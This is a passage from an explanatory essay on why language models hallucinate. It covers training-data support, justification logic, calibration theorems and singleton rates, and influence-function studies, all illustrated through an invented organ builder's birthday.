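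Facts also go out of date. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. When asked after the 2024 Paris games which city most recently hosted the Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. They don't count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the data. That is a little generous, since the data support only the claim that Tokyo was the latest host as of September 2023. The data also show that the games take place every four years, so a careful reader who knew it was now December 2024 would expect there to have been another.

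### One birthday, six cases

The table follows Brekke through six situations. A birthday can't change, so the last row uses her job instead.

| What the corpus contains, and what the model outputs | Does support exist? | Does the output rest on it? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent sources give 14 March; the model outputs 14 March | Yes, strong | Yes | Yes |
| One obituary gives 14 March; the model outputs 14 March | Yes, moderate | Yes | Yes |
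| No passage bears on her birthday; the model outputs 3 July | No | No, there is nothing to rest on | No |
| Many sources give 11 March, wrongly; the model outputs 11 March | Yes, but less than the page count suggests if they copied | Yes | No |
| One obituary gives 14 March; the model guesses and happens to output 14 March | Yes, moderate | No | Yes |
| Many sources from 2021 describe her as head of a workshop in Bergen; the model outputs that she runs it, but she has retired | Yes for 2021, weaker for today | Yes | Not any more |

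The third column is a stipulation here. Finding out whether a real model's output rests on a given passage takes experiments.

The two rows with the obituary have the same corpus, sentence and true date, and differ only in what produced the output. If the obituary had given 9 August, the model that relied on it would have output 9 August, while the model that guessed would still have output 14 March. The guessing model is like Ingrid, who had good evidence about the neighbourhood but went by the black cat. Training on the obituary may have changed that model too little to affect its answer.

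Under Bang and colleagues' definition, only the invented 3 July is a hallucination, and it would still be one if Brekke had been born that day. But 14 March is not a hallucination even though the model guessed it, because the date is consistent with the obituary. The definition compares the output with the training data and does not consider how the model produced the output.

The three false outputs call for different remedies. A model with no evidence for a claim should abstain. Abstaining would make less sense for the model that repeats 11 March, because it has plenty of evidence for that date. In that case, somebody needs to correct the record. In the workshop case, the model needs newer information or should at least attach a date to its claim.

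### Who can look up the support?

All this is easy to fill in for an invented person and corpus, but for a real model we usually can't fill in even the column about whether support exists. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 95 publications on where training data come from and how to trace them, reports that the major developers keep the data behind their leading models secret. Even an open collection such as FineWeb, which a program can search, has 15 trillion tokens, too many for anyone to read.

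Popular sets of trivia questions measure whether a model's answers are true. To measure whether the model departs from its training data, researchers would also need to know that the data contain the answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that researchers generally haven't established this. A model could therefore answer wrongly because it failed to reproduce a fact in its data or because the fact was never there.

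Bang and colleagues rely on assumptions about what the training data contains. They write some questions from Wikipedia, which they presume is in the training data of most advanced models, and others about things that don't exist, such as a made-up bookshop in Hong Kong. A model ought to answer the Wikipedia questions and decline the others. The design is sensible, but it covers only the two extremes. Solveig Brekke, with her one obituary, falls between them, where it is hardest to know what the corpus contains.

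### How much of a source's standing passes to the output

Suppose the obituary's author had seen Brekke's birth certificate. Does the certificate then support the model's answer of 14 March? Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that a model's performance is as good as the epistemic standing of its training data. On this view, a model reliably transmits what people have already reasoned out. It has no access to their reasons and can't evaluate the evidence itself, so it reproduces errors in the data just as readily.

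People often pass on claims without the grounds for them. Hila notes that students take most of their abstract knowledge from textbooks and that commuters cross bridges without checking the engineering. Passing on claims this way can meet a reliabilist standard of justification, but Hila thinks it can't provide reflective justification, where the knower understands why the claim is well founded. People have reflective justification for a few things and rely on others for the rest, but they can also ask whether those others deserve trust.

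Taken literally, "as good as the data" is wrong, because an output can be either worse or better supported than the data suggests. The guessed 14 March is much worse than the data, since the corpus contained a good obituary that went unused. Hila accepts that hallucinations can also come from the training process and from the way a program picks its words, so this is more a problem with the slogan than with the argument. An output can also be better supported than any single passage. Two independent sources that would each leave the odds at 9 to 1 raise them past 29,000 to 1 together, and the newsletter and the Einstein pages jointly support a date that neither contains.

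A more careful version would be that an output inherits standing only from the passages it rests on, taken together. The false date of 11 March would then have whatever standing its sources had, which could be quite a lot if they were careful newspapers that Brekke herself had misled.

### Writing the reason into the claim

In Tuyuca, a language of Colombia and Brazil, when a speaker reports that a man played football, the verb ending has to show whether the speaker saw him play, heard it, saw traces such as footprints, learned it from someone else, or is assuming it from his habits. Šekrst's *Unjustified untrue “beliefs”* cites this as a case where the kind of evidence is part of the statement, and proposes something similar for language models, using a formal system called justification logic.

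Ordinary logics of knowledge have a symbol for "someone knows $X$" but none for how. Justification logic replaces it with $t{:}X$, which means that $t$ is a justification for $X$. Its basic rule, called application, combines reasons:

$$s{:}(F \to G) \to (t{:}F \to [s \cdot t]{:}G)$$

If $s$ justifies "if $F$ then $G$" and $t$ justifies $F$, then the two together justify $G$. For the Einstein case, let $K$ be that Brekke shares Einstein's birthday, $E$ that his is 14 March, and $B$ that hers is. Write $n$ for the newsletter, $e$ for the pages about Einstein, and $a$ for the bit of reasoning that $K$ and $E$ give $B$. Then

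$$n{:}K, \quad e{:}E, \quad a{:}(K \to (E \to B)) \quad \text{yield} \quad [(a \cdot n) \cdot e]{:}B$$

The term in front of $B$ records everything the conclusion depends on. If the newsletter turns out to be a hoax, we can see which conclusions relied on it.

Šekrst suggests treating the training data as the justification for a model's predictions. A hallucination is then a prediction that the data don't justify. In the notation, the model outputs $X$, but there is no $t$ built from the corpus for which $t{:}X$ holds. The invented date of 3 July is an example. The definition doesn't require the prediction to be false, even though the paper's title includes the word "untrue", so an invented date that happens to be correct is also a hallucination.

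The framework also allows for claims that are supported but false, if we omit an optional axiom called factivity, $t{:}F \to F$, under which anything justified is true. The axiom suits mathematical proofs, but Šekrst rejects it for training data because it would make a claim true as soon as somebody posted it on social media. Without the axiom, the newspapers can justify the date 11 March even though it is wrong.

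So the notation can express most of the table, but the hard part is deciding, before writing any formula, that an obituary supports a claim about a birthday and that a forum post doesn't, or doesn't support it enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that justification logic doesn't cover what it takes for $t$ to justify $F$, much as elementary logic doesn't cover which sentences are true.

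Šekrst proposes ranking sources in five levels, with scientific papers and edited encyclopaedias at the top, followed by Wikipedia, established news outlets, social media, and unverified websites. A program would search the web for a model's claim and label the claim with the level of the source it found. This checks the claim after the model has produced it, but doesn't show that the training data supported it. The ranking is a reasonable start, but it grades websites rather than individual claims. The parish newsletter would rank at the bottom, even though its editor may know Brekke's birthday first-hand.

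The logic also handles multiple sources poorly. Its sum axiom, $s{:}F \to [s + t]{:}F$, means that if $s$ justifies a claim, so does $s$ combined with anything else. The Encyclopedia illustrates this with two volumes of an encyclopaedia. If one contains a sufficient justification, so does the pair, but the axiom does not make two sources better than one. Šekrst wants it to do more, and suggests that two second-level sources together might come close to a first-level one, but also warns that the number of justifications does not measure truth. The axiom also does not distinguish an independent source from a copy.

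The basic logic also has no defeaters. Suppose the newspaper prints a correction a week after the obituary, giving Brekke's birthday as 15 March. If $o$ is the obituary and $c$ is the correction, the axiom still gives $[o + c]{:}B$, so the two together justify the claim that the birthday is 14 March. This is harmless if $t{:}X$ means only that $t$ is relevant evidence, of the sort a court would admit and then weigh, but plainly wrong if it means that the claim deserves belief.

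The formalism does help separate two reasons for the same claim. Bertrand Russell described a man who correctly believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with B. The Prime Minister was Campbell-Bannerman, but the man thinks it was Balfour. Justification logic can write $r{:}B$ for the right reason and $w{:}B$ for the wrong one, where $B$ is now the claim about the name. When both are assumed, the wrong reason looks as good as the right one, because $B$ is true anyway. The Encyclopedia drops the assumption $r{:}B$ and shows that $w{:}B$ no longer guarantees $B$. A model that confused Brekke with another organ builder born on the same day would be in the same position as Russell's man. One could imagine testing it in the same way, by removing the obituary from the corpus and retraining the model.

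Šekrst's definition does not count the guess of 14 March as a hallucination, because the obituary is in the corpus and so $o{:}B$ holds. To distinguish this model from one that relied on the obituary, the logic would need another symbol for the reason that actually produced the output.

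## Why does training lead to claims the data do not support?

A model may give 3 July as Brekke's birthday when nothing in its corpus bears on the date. Pretraining would still lead to dates like this one even if developers removed every false sentence from the corpus. The argument for this goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which starts from the difference between predicting text and stating facts.

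"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so a good predictor of text has to give them, taken together, a fair amount of probability. This is harmless in a phone keyboard, which only has to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a language model that generates text draws its words from the same probabilities, so it produces made-up statements about what people ate. Almost all of these are false, because far more combinations of person, dish, place and day are possible than ever happened.

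Kalai and Vempala proved a theorem about why training leads to unsupported claims, using a simplified model that produces statements without being asked anything. Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem in 2026 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

### Judging statements and generating them

The proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Each plausible statement belongs either to the valid statements, $V$, or to the errors, $E$. Judging is modeled as a quiz in which half the statements come from real text, which we assume is all valid, and the other half are picked at random from $E$. The task is to decide whether each statement is valid.

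A language model can take this quiz without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. We count it as accepting a statement if the probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and as rejecting it otherwise. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of the quiz it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\text{err}$ for the share of errors among the statements it generates. Theorem 1 is then

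$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of real text.

The model can go wrong on the quiz in two ways, and each of them shows up roughly doubled in what it generates.

It may accept a falsehood. The model generates each accepted falsehood with probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice the probability, $1/(2|E|)$, that the same falsehood comes up in the quiz.

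The model may also reject truths. Suppose the truths it rejects make up 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the quiz. If the model is calibrated, it gives 30% of its own probability to the statements it rejects. The truths among them receive little of it, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes to falsehoods, which is again about twice the 15% of the quiz that the model gets wrong.

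Suppose a model is asked for the birthday of a stranger whom the corpus never mentions, and it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year. Each day gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the quiz wrong. If the right date and "I don't know" are the two valid answers, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364 in 365, or 99.7%.

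The model spreads its probability across the dates as it should, and the unsupported claim arises only when the program samples one of them and states it. The theorem explains that claim but not its confident tone.

### Why accurate text is not enough

Theorem 1 already assumes that the training text contains no errors. With errors in the text, one would expect a model to do worse.

A model trained on such text could avoid all mistakes by reciting training documents word for word or by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would predict new text badly. A model that matched the true distribution of language exactly would also make no mistakes, but fitting it would take an unlimited corpus. A real model is trained on a finite corpus, and new text will always include some facts that weren't in it. To predict well, the model has to assign some probability to statements it has never seen,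 without knowing which of them are true.

Kalai and colleagues' result holds no matter how many "I don't know" replies developers add to the corpus. A model learns from these replies how often people say they don't know, which depends on what those people knew and not on what the model has seen. If one in ten replies about birthdays is "I don't know", a calibrated model can abstain on one in ten questions about strangers and make up a date for the other nine.

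The argument also needs $\delta$ to be small, which it should be after pretraining. Suppose the statements a model accepts make up 50% of real text, but the model gives them only 40% of its probability. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and shrinking the rest to match, would lower the average penalty, so an optimisation algorithm that had settled at a minimum would already have made that change. A small $\delta$ is a weak requirement, since even a model that knew nothing and gave every statement the same probability would meet it.

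### Estimating what the corpus leaves out

A model's error rate depends on how much lies outside its training data. Theorem 3 estimates this rate for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, so knowing some of them does not help a model predict the others. OpenAI compares this to sorting pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no number of photographs will teach it to sort the animals by birthday.

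In the formal version, each question $c$ has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong ones. A question is a singleton if exactly one of the $N$ training examples answers it. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by $N$. For any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

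The third term accounts for chance in which facts end up in the corpus. In the supplement, Kalai and colleagues derive its general form, $6\ln(3N/\gamma)/\sqrt{N}$, where $\gamma$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.01 makes the numerator $34.2 + 6\ln N$, and they round the 34.2 up to 35.

As an illustration, suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20 and the model is perfectly calibrated. Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers.

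| Training examples, $N$ | Term for wrong answers | Term for chance | Error rate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| 1 million | 0.005 | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.329 | no bound (the result is negative) |

So the common summary, that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear once in the training data, is nearly right for a very large corpus but quite wrong for a small one. Miscalibration, $\delta$, is subtracted from the bound, so a $\delta$ of 0.10 lowers the bound in the first row to 0.09.

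The 20% is also a share of training examples, not of people. If eight of ten mentions are of Einstein and the other two are of two different people, the singleton rate is 20%, although two of the three people are singletons. The error rate is weighted the same way, which assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often the corpus mentions them. Users who ask mostly about obscure people will get more errors than the theorem suggests.

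The singleton rate, the share of examples whose question is answered only once in the corpus, is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be one the corpus lacks. Statisticians call that chance the missing mass. The idea comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose one example is removed from the corpus at random. If its question was a singleton, none of the remaining examples answer it; otherwise, at least one does. The singleton rate is therefore the chance that an example would be new to a corpus made up of all the others. Adding one more example to a large corpus is almost the same situation, so the chance that it contains a new fact is about the same.

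A model can't do well on the missing part, because nothing in the training depends on the birthdays of people the corpus never mentions. We can therefore treat those birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. Whatever dates the model accepts or rejects, it will on average get half of the quiz about these people wrong. Theorem 1 doubles this quiz error, which makes the error rate about as large as the missing mass.

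The estimate assumes that each example is drawn independently, but examples in web text are not. If a second website reprinted every obituary, the singleton rate would drop to zero, although the corpus would cover no more people. Copies that developers fail to remove make the corpus look more complete than it is.

### A fact seen once is still in the corpus

The theorem uses the facts that appear once in the training data only to estimate how many others are missing, and the errors it predicts concern the missing ones. Readers can easily take it to mean instead that models get the once-seen facts wrong. The abstract of the 2026 paper rather encourages this misreading, since Kalai and colleagues write there that facts without repeated support "yield unavoidable errors".

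The second half of Theorem 3 makes this plain. Kalai and colleagues describe a training method that is perfectly calibrated and errs about as little as the bound allows. It memorises every answer in the corpus, including those that appear once. For any other question it abstains as often as the text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a probability of at least 99%, its error rate satisfies

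$$\text{err} \;\le\; \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For the birthdays in the first row of the table, this is just under 0.20, so the two bounds are nearly equal. Such a model would make errors only about people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't give, so it would never give a wrong date for Brekke if her obituary were in the corpus.

A real network may well fail on the obituary too, but it would then be failing to learn from support that exists. A high singleton rate is not evidence that the support is missing.

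The middle term of the upper bound is the share of lucky guesses. For birthdays it is 0.20 divided by 365, or about one answer in 1,800, so nearly every unsupported date is also false. Suppose the question instead had only two possible answers, such as whether a stranger was born in an odd or an even year. The same method would still produce unsupported claims in about 20% of cases, but half of them would be true, so the error rate would be about 10%. A test that counts only false answers would therefore find about half as many errors on odd and even years as on birthdays, even though the model has no more basis for its answers.

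### What happens when facts repeat

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appears in the training data. A "monofact" is a fact that appears once. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Such a model can easily start in one record and finish in another, and so credit a film to someone who had nothing to do with it.

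As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records among those the models generated rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. A final share below 100% is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration from the share of once-seen facts, because Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose along with that share. They also warn that the exact slope changes with the model and the data, so the direction of the effect is a firmer finding than the slope.

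They then tried to lower the error rate by deliberately miscalibrating the models, without changing the share of once-seen facts. They used small neural language models and 10,000 invented biographies. In one run, about 28% of the training examples were once-seen. Two-thirds of the way through training, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times, and the rate of false statements fell by about 40%.

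Repeating examples in training raises the probability the model gives them. A calibrated model reserves some probability for statements it hasn't seen, because new text will contain some, and nearly all its inventions come from that share. After the repetition, the model produces the repeated facts more often than they would occur in new text and produces unseen statements less often, although it has learned nothing new about which unseen statements are true. In the theorem's terms, $\delta$ rises and the lower bound on errors falls.

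The 40% figure has limited relevance to chatbots because Miao and Kearns measured it on biographies that the model wrote freely. They also gave the models prompts to complete, such as the start of a sentence about a named person's birthday. On these prompts, the model trained on repeated biographies stayed at roughly the accuracy it had reached before the repetition, while a model trained without repetition kept improving slowly. A chatbot user who asks about one particular person is giving the model a similar prompt, so repeating other people's biographies in training does little to make the answer more accurate.

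The result also depended on the type of network. The 40% reduction came from T5-Small, which has separate parts for reading and writing text. GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has no such division. In the two versions of GPT-2 that Miao and Kearns tested, repetition late in training increased false statements, and repetition at the start reduced them by only 8 to 10%.

### Errors about things the corpus does contain

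Chatbots have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles. In 2023 an American court fined lawyers $5,000 over legal cases a chatbot had made up. The singleton rate doesn't explain invented references well. Kalai and Vempala point out that publishing is meant to make work known, and that even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's website, in a curriculum vitae and in several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, so the theorem gives no reason to expect many invented ones.

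Language models still often make claims the data do not support. In May 2025, researchers at OpenAI asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's 2001 doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007.

Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the model being a poor fit for the task. A database built from the same training text would return the right titles, and letting a model search such a database helps even though it adds no new evidence. The training text must therefore have already contained the support, and the model failed to use it.

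In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) argue more specifically that the network runs out of memory. A model may have billions of weights, but most of that capacity goes to grammar, reasoning and other things that help with every sentence, and arbitrary facts compete for what remains. It is less obvious why a shortage of memory should lead a model to invent facts, since a person who runs out of memory forgets them.

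To study this, Guo and Li made the task as easy as they could. The model has seen every true fact, so anything it hasn't seen counts as false, and it only has to say how confident it is that a given statement is one of the facts. They then worked out the least memory that would do. If the model is to accept all the facts and wrongly accept a share $\varepsilon$ of the falsehoods, it needs about

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ bits per fact}$$

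provided that facts are rare among plausible statements. Wrongly accepting 1% costs about 6.6 bits for each fact, and every halving of that share costs one bit more. One per cent sounds small, but suppose there are a million plausible references that don't exist for every one that does. The model would then accept 10,000 fakes for each real reference.

Guo and Li also worked out the best strategy for a model with too little memory under the logarithmic penalty used in training. It is to give high confidence to every fact, no confidence to most falsehoods, and *the same* high confidence to the remaining falsehoods. Hedging on everything or forgetting some of the facts would incur a larger penalty. They saw this tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in larger language models that they trained on made-up identity codes and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

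This account describes a model that judges statements rather than writing them, so applying it to invented references takes some extrapolation. If that extrapolation holds, a model can make confident claims without support in two quite different ways. When it makes up a stranger's birthday, it has spread its probability thinly over the year, which is a sign of guessing to anyone who can see the probabilities. But a model that has run out of memory for facts may be as sure of a fake reference as of a real one, and its probabilities would then not reveal the problem.

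Models can also miscount letters because they receive text as tokens rather than as separate letters. When the same OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, and two other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. Spelling follows rules, so the count isn't an arbitrary fact, and a careful reader of the corpus could easily get it right. But for the network, the word may be split into tokens like D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one D.

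For models that can't represent a task well, Kalai and colleagues prove another bound, Theorem 4, which doesn't require calibration. If each question has exactly one right answer out of at least $C$ choices, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

where $\text{opt}$ is the smallest share of the quiz that any model of that type could get wrong. They illustrate it with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model sees only "out of" and can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It gets half the quiz wrong, and with two choices the bound says that it must get at least half of its completions wrong too. No amount of extra text would help, since the information is in the sentence and the model can't reach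 it.

Models make other mistakes that have little to do with missing facts. They may repeat a falsehood from the training text, as with 11 March. They may get a trick question wrong, such as whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead, because it is too unlike anything in that text. And some questions can't be answered by any practical computation, such as what a well-encrypted message says.

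### Must a language model hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala say in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that readers should not take the title as proof that hallucination is unavoidable. The theorems apply to models that are close to calibrated, which pretraining tends to produce, and later training can change that. OpenAI gives the example of a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because it abstains far more often than people do in ordinary text.

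Post-training pushes models some way in this direction. According to Kalai and Vempala, it made GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, hallucinate less and become less well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam. Chatbots still guess as much as they do partly because most of the tests developers use give no credit for abstaining.

However, miscalibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that the decisive property is whether a model ever makes statements that were not in its training data, which they call innovation. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not, and a larger corpus won't prevent this as long as the model continues to innovate. This fits what Miao and Kearns found, since their repeated examples worked by keeping the model closer to what it had seen.

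A language model can make justified claims that its corpus doesn't contain. For example, it can state that 17 is less than 124,398 without guessing, even if nobody has ever written that down. The result leaves no room for such claims because it depends on an assumption, which Das and Srivastava take from Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is about right for strangers' birthdays, but it fails wherever the corpus contains a pattern or the premises of an argument. If the newsletter says that Brekke shares Einstein's birthday, for instance, a model can work out her birthday from his.

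Many claims fall somewhere between arithmetic and birthdays. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, study scientific conjectures that the data make plausible without settling. If each conjecture of this kind has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, then the ratio of true to false ones among those a model produces should, on average, satisfy

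$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{true conjectures}}{\text{false conjectures}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If each of a model's conjectures has a 50% chance of being true, the model makes, on average, one false claim for every discovery. If it makes only safer conjectures, a larger share of them will be true, but the discoveries will be less surprising.

They tested the theory by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched an item in a test set compiled after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with more facts that appeared only once made more discoveries, in both fields and both model families tested. A high singleton rate leads a model to produce more output that isn't in its data. Whether that is a fault depends on how much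 the data can support beyond the facts they contain. Training a model to abstain from everything it hasn't seen would stop it from inventing birthdays, but also from proposing new materials.

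## Does the supporting text actually produce the claim?

Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman, two philosophers at the University of Tennessee, think it doesn't. In a guest article for the technology news site VentureBeat, they argue that when a language model states something true, evidence for it probably exists somewhere in the training data but "played no role in the LLM's output". They compare people who rely on such answers to travellers imagined by Dharmottara, a Buddhist philosopher in eighth-century India. The travellers see a mirage, walk towards it in search of water, and happen to find water under a rock at that spot. They were right that there was water there, but they believed it only because of the mirage.

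Kallay and Gehrman's charge here is about basing. They accept that the support exists but say it isn't why the model makes the claim. They infer this from the fact that developers train models to continue patterns in text, and they cite no experiments. The inference seems too quick, because the patterns come from the training text, and for many claims that text includes the evidence. The mirage would have looked the same without the water, but a model might well have given Brekke a different birthday if her obituary hadn't been in the training text, though whether it would have is an empirical question.

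### Estimating influence from gradients

Researchers can't delete every passage of a large corpus in turn, as they might delete Brekke's obituary, because each deletion needs its own training run. They instead use a method called influence functions to estimate the effect of each deletion from a single trained model.

The method compares gradients. A passage's gradient is a list with one number for each weight in the network, giving how fast the training penalty on that passage would change if that weight went up slightly. Suppose the optimisation algorithm takes one small step, of size $\eta$, on a passage $z$. The penalty $L$ on a claim $q$, such as "Brekke was born on 14 March", then changes by about

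$$\Delta L(q) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(q) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ lowers the penalty on $q$ and makes the claim more probable. If they are at right angles, training on $z$ does not change that probability.

That covers adding a passage. For removing one, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) set out the standard derivation in *Under the Influence*. Training minimises the average penalty over $n$ passages, and at the minimum the gradients of all the passages cancel out. Removing $z$ upsets this balance, so the weights have to move to a new minimum. How far they move depends on how sharply the penalty curves around the old one, which a matrix $H$, the Hessian, describes. The penalty on $q$ then rises by about

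$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The inverse of $H$ discounts changes to the weights that the other passages hold firmly in place.

This derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum, which it rarely does. It also considers one passage at a time. If a hundred pages give Brekke's birthday, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page may get a low score even though together they produced the answer.

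### Stating a fact and moving the model

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply this approach to a full pretraining corpus with thousands of questions, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million passages of web text, about 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers. It compares only the directions of the gradients, because long passages with large gradients would otherwise rank highest for every question. It also gives less weight to features the test questions share, such as their wording.

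For each of 5,415 facts, phrased like "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", they ranked all 365 million passages by estimated influence on the correct answer. They also ranked the passages with BM25, an ordinary keyword search that doesn't use the model.

| | Keyword search | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank of the first passage that states the fact | 0.687 | 0.338 |
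| Facts with such a passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the correct answer's probability after training on a top-ten passage | 0.83% | 2.11% |

The first measure of support is the mean reciprocal rank. A fact scores 1 if the highest-ranked passage that states it comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and 1/10 if it comes tenth, and these scores are then averaged. Another language model judged whether a passage stated the fact, and it was wrong in 11 to 13% of the cases that people checked.

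The last row shows influence. To measure it, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much more probable the correct answer became. Passages chosen by TrackStar raised that probability over two and a half times as much as those from the keyword search. In a smaller trial, TrackStar's passages also raised it more than sentences already known to state the fact, by 0.90% against 0.52%.

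This looks like good evidence for Kallay and Gehrman, but the extra training step measures what a passage would do to a model that has finished training, which can differ from what it did during training. An obituary may score low because the model has already learned the date from it. Chang and colleagues suspect this kind of saturation for the most common facts. The test also favours TrackStar, which picks passages by predicting what a training step on them would do. So stating a fact is clearly different from influencing the model, but the passages that state the fact may still have influenced it during training.

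The individual rankings are more revealing. These were the top passages for some of the correct answers:

| Correct answer | Passage that TrackStar ranked first |
|---|---|
| Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa | A biography of Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California |
| Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch | A family history that records his birth in Amsterdam |
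| Disneyland is named after Walt Disney | A history of Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw |
| Cadillac was formed in Detroit | Notes for a podcast about comics |

The model gave the right city for Shumye's death, but the top passage shares only a first name with him. The second passage is a reader's comment on another Alemayehu's song about Addis Ababa. Chang and colleagues think that in such cases the model guesses from statistical associations, for example between names and nationalities. If the corpus also contained an obituary of Shumye, this case would be close to what Kallay and Gehrman describe.

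An Ethiopian name is some evidence about where a person died, so the answer had weak support, much as a Norwegian name weakly supports the claim about Brekke's nationality. The Dutch case has stronger support, since someone born in Amsterdam probably grew up speaking Dutch. The Gerlaw passage gives no information about Disneyland, though it may reinforce the pattern that places are named after people with similar names. The podcast notes are presumably noise.

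Passages that directly stated the fact also ranked highly. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, almost 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one name. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts.

### Where the wrong answers came from

The model got 1,592 of the 5,415 facts wrong. For these, Chang and colleagues also ranked passages by their influence on the model's wrong answer. If the model had mostly repeated errors in its corpus, such as the 11 March date that newspapers gave for Brekke, passages stating the wrong answer should have ranked near the top.

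For 28.5% of the answers marked wrong, at least one of the top ten passages stated what the model had answered. Many of these answers weren't actually wrong. The model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as actor, while the test's answer was "comedian", and he is both. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, while the test's answer was Australia, and both countries have a Victoria Park. Far more of the influential passages only matched a name or part of one, which suggests that more of the errors came from guessing than from repeating falsehoods.

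Chang and colleagues also found that as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion weights, and as training went on, the passages TrackStar ranked as most influential stated the fact more often, though a gap between influence and support remained. They infer that better models rely more on text that states the facts. That is plausible, but they traced the correct answer whether or not the model had given it, and small models got far fewer facts right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from larger models having learned more of the facts.

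### Deleting the evidence

These are estimates, so it helps to compare them with experiments in which researchers actually removed text. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers publish the training data and snapshots saved during training. They found facts that a model first got right at a certain snapshot and went back to the snapshot before it. In the training data used between the two, they replaced every document that named both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris", and then repeated that stretch of training.

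Accuracy on those facts fell, while other facts were hardly affected. But the models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for the type of question. Accuracy fell to the baseline only when Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned *either* name, which was 17 to 44% of the text. When they instead moved documents that named both into an earlier stretch of training, the models learned the facts earlier.

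So the documents play a role. The source of the remaining correct answers is less clear. The models had already been trained on earlier parts of the corpus, which could include the same facts, and several documents can support a fact in combination. Many of the replaced documents also didn't state the fact, since a text can mention Paris and France without saying that Paris is the capital of France.

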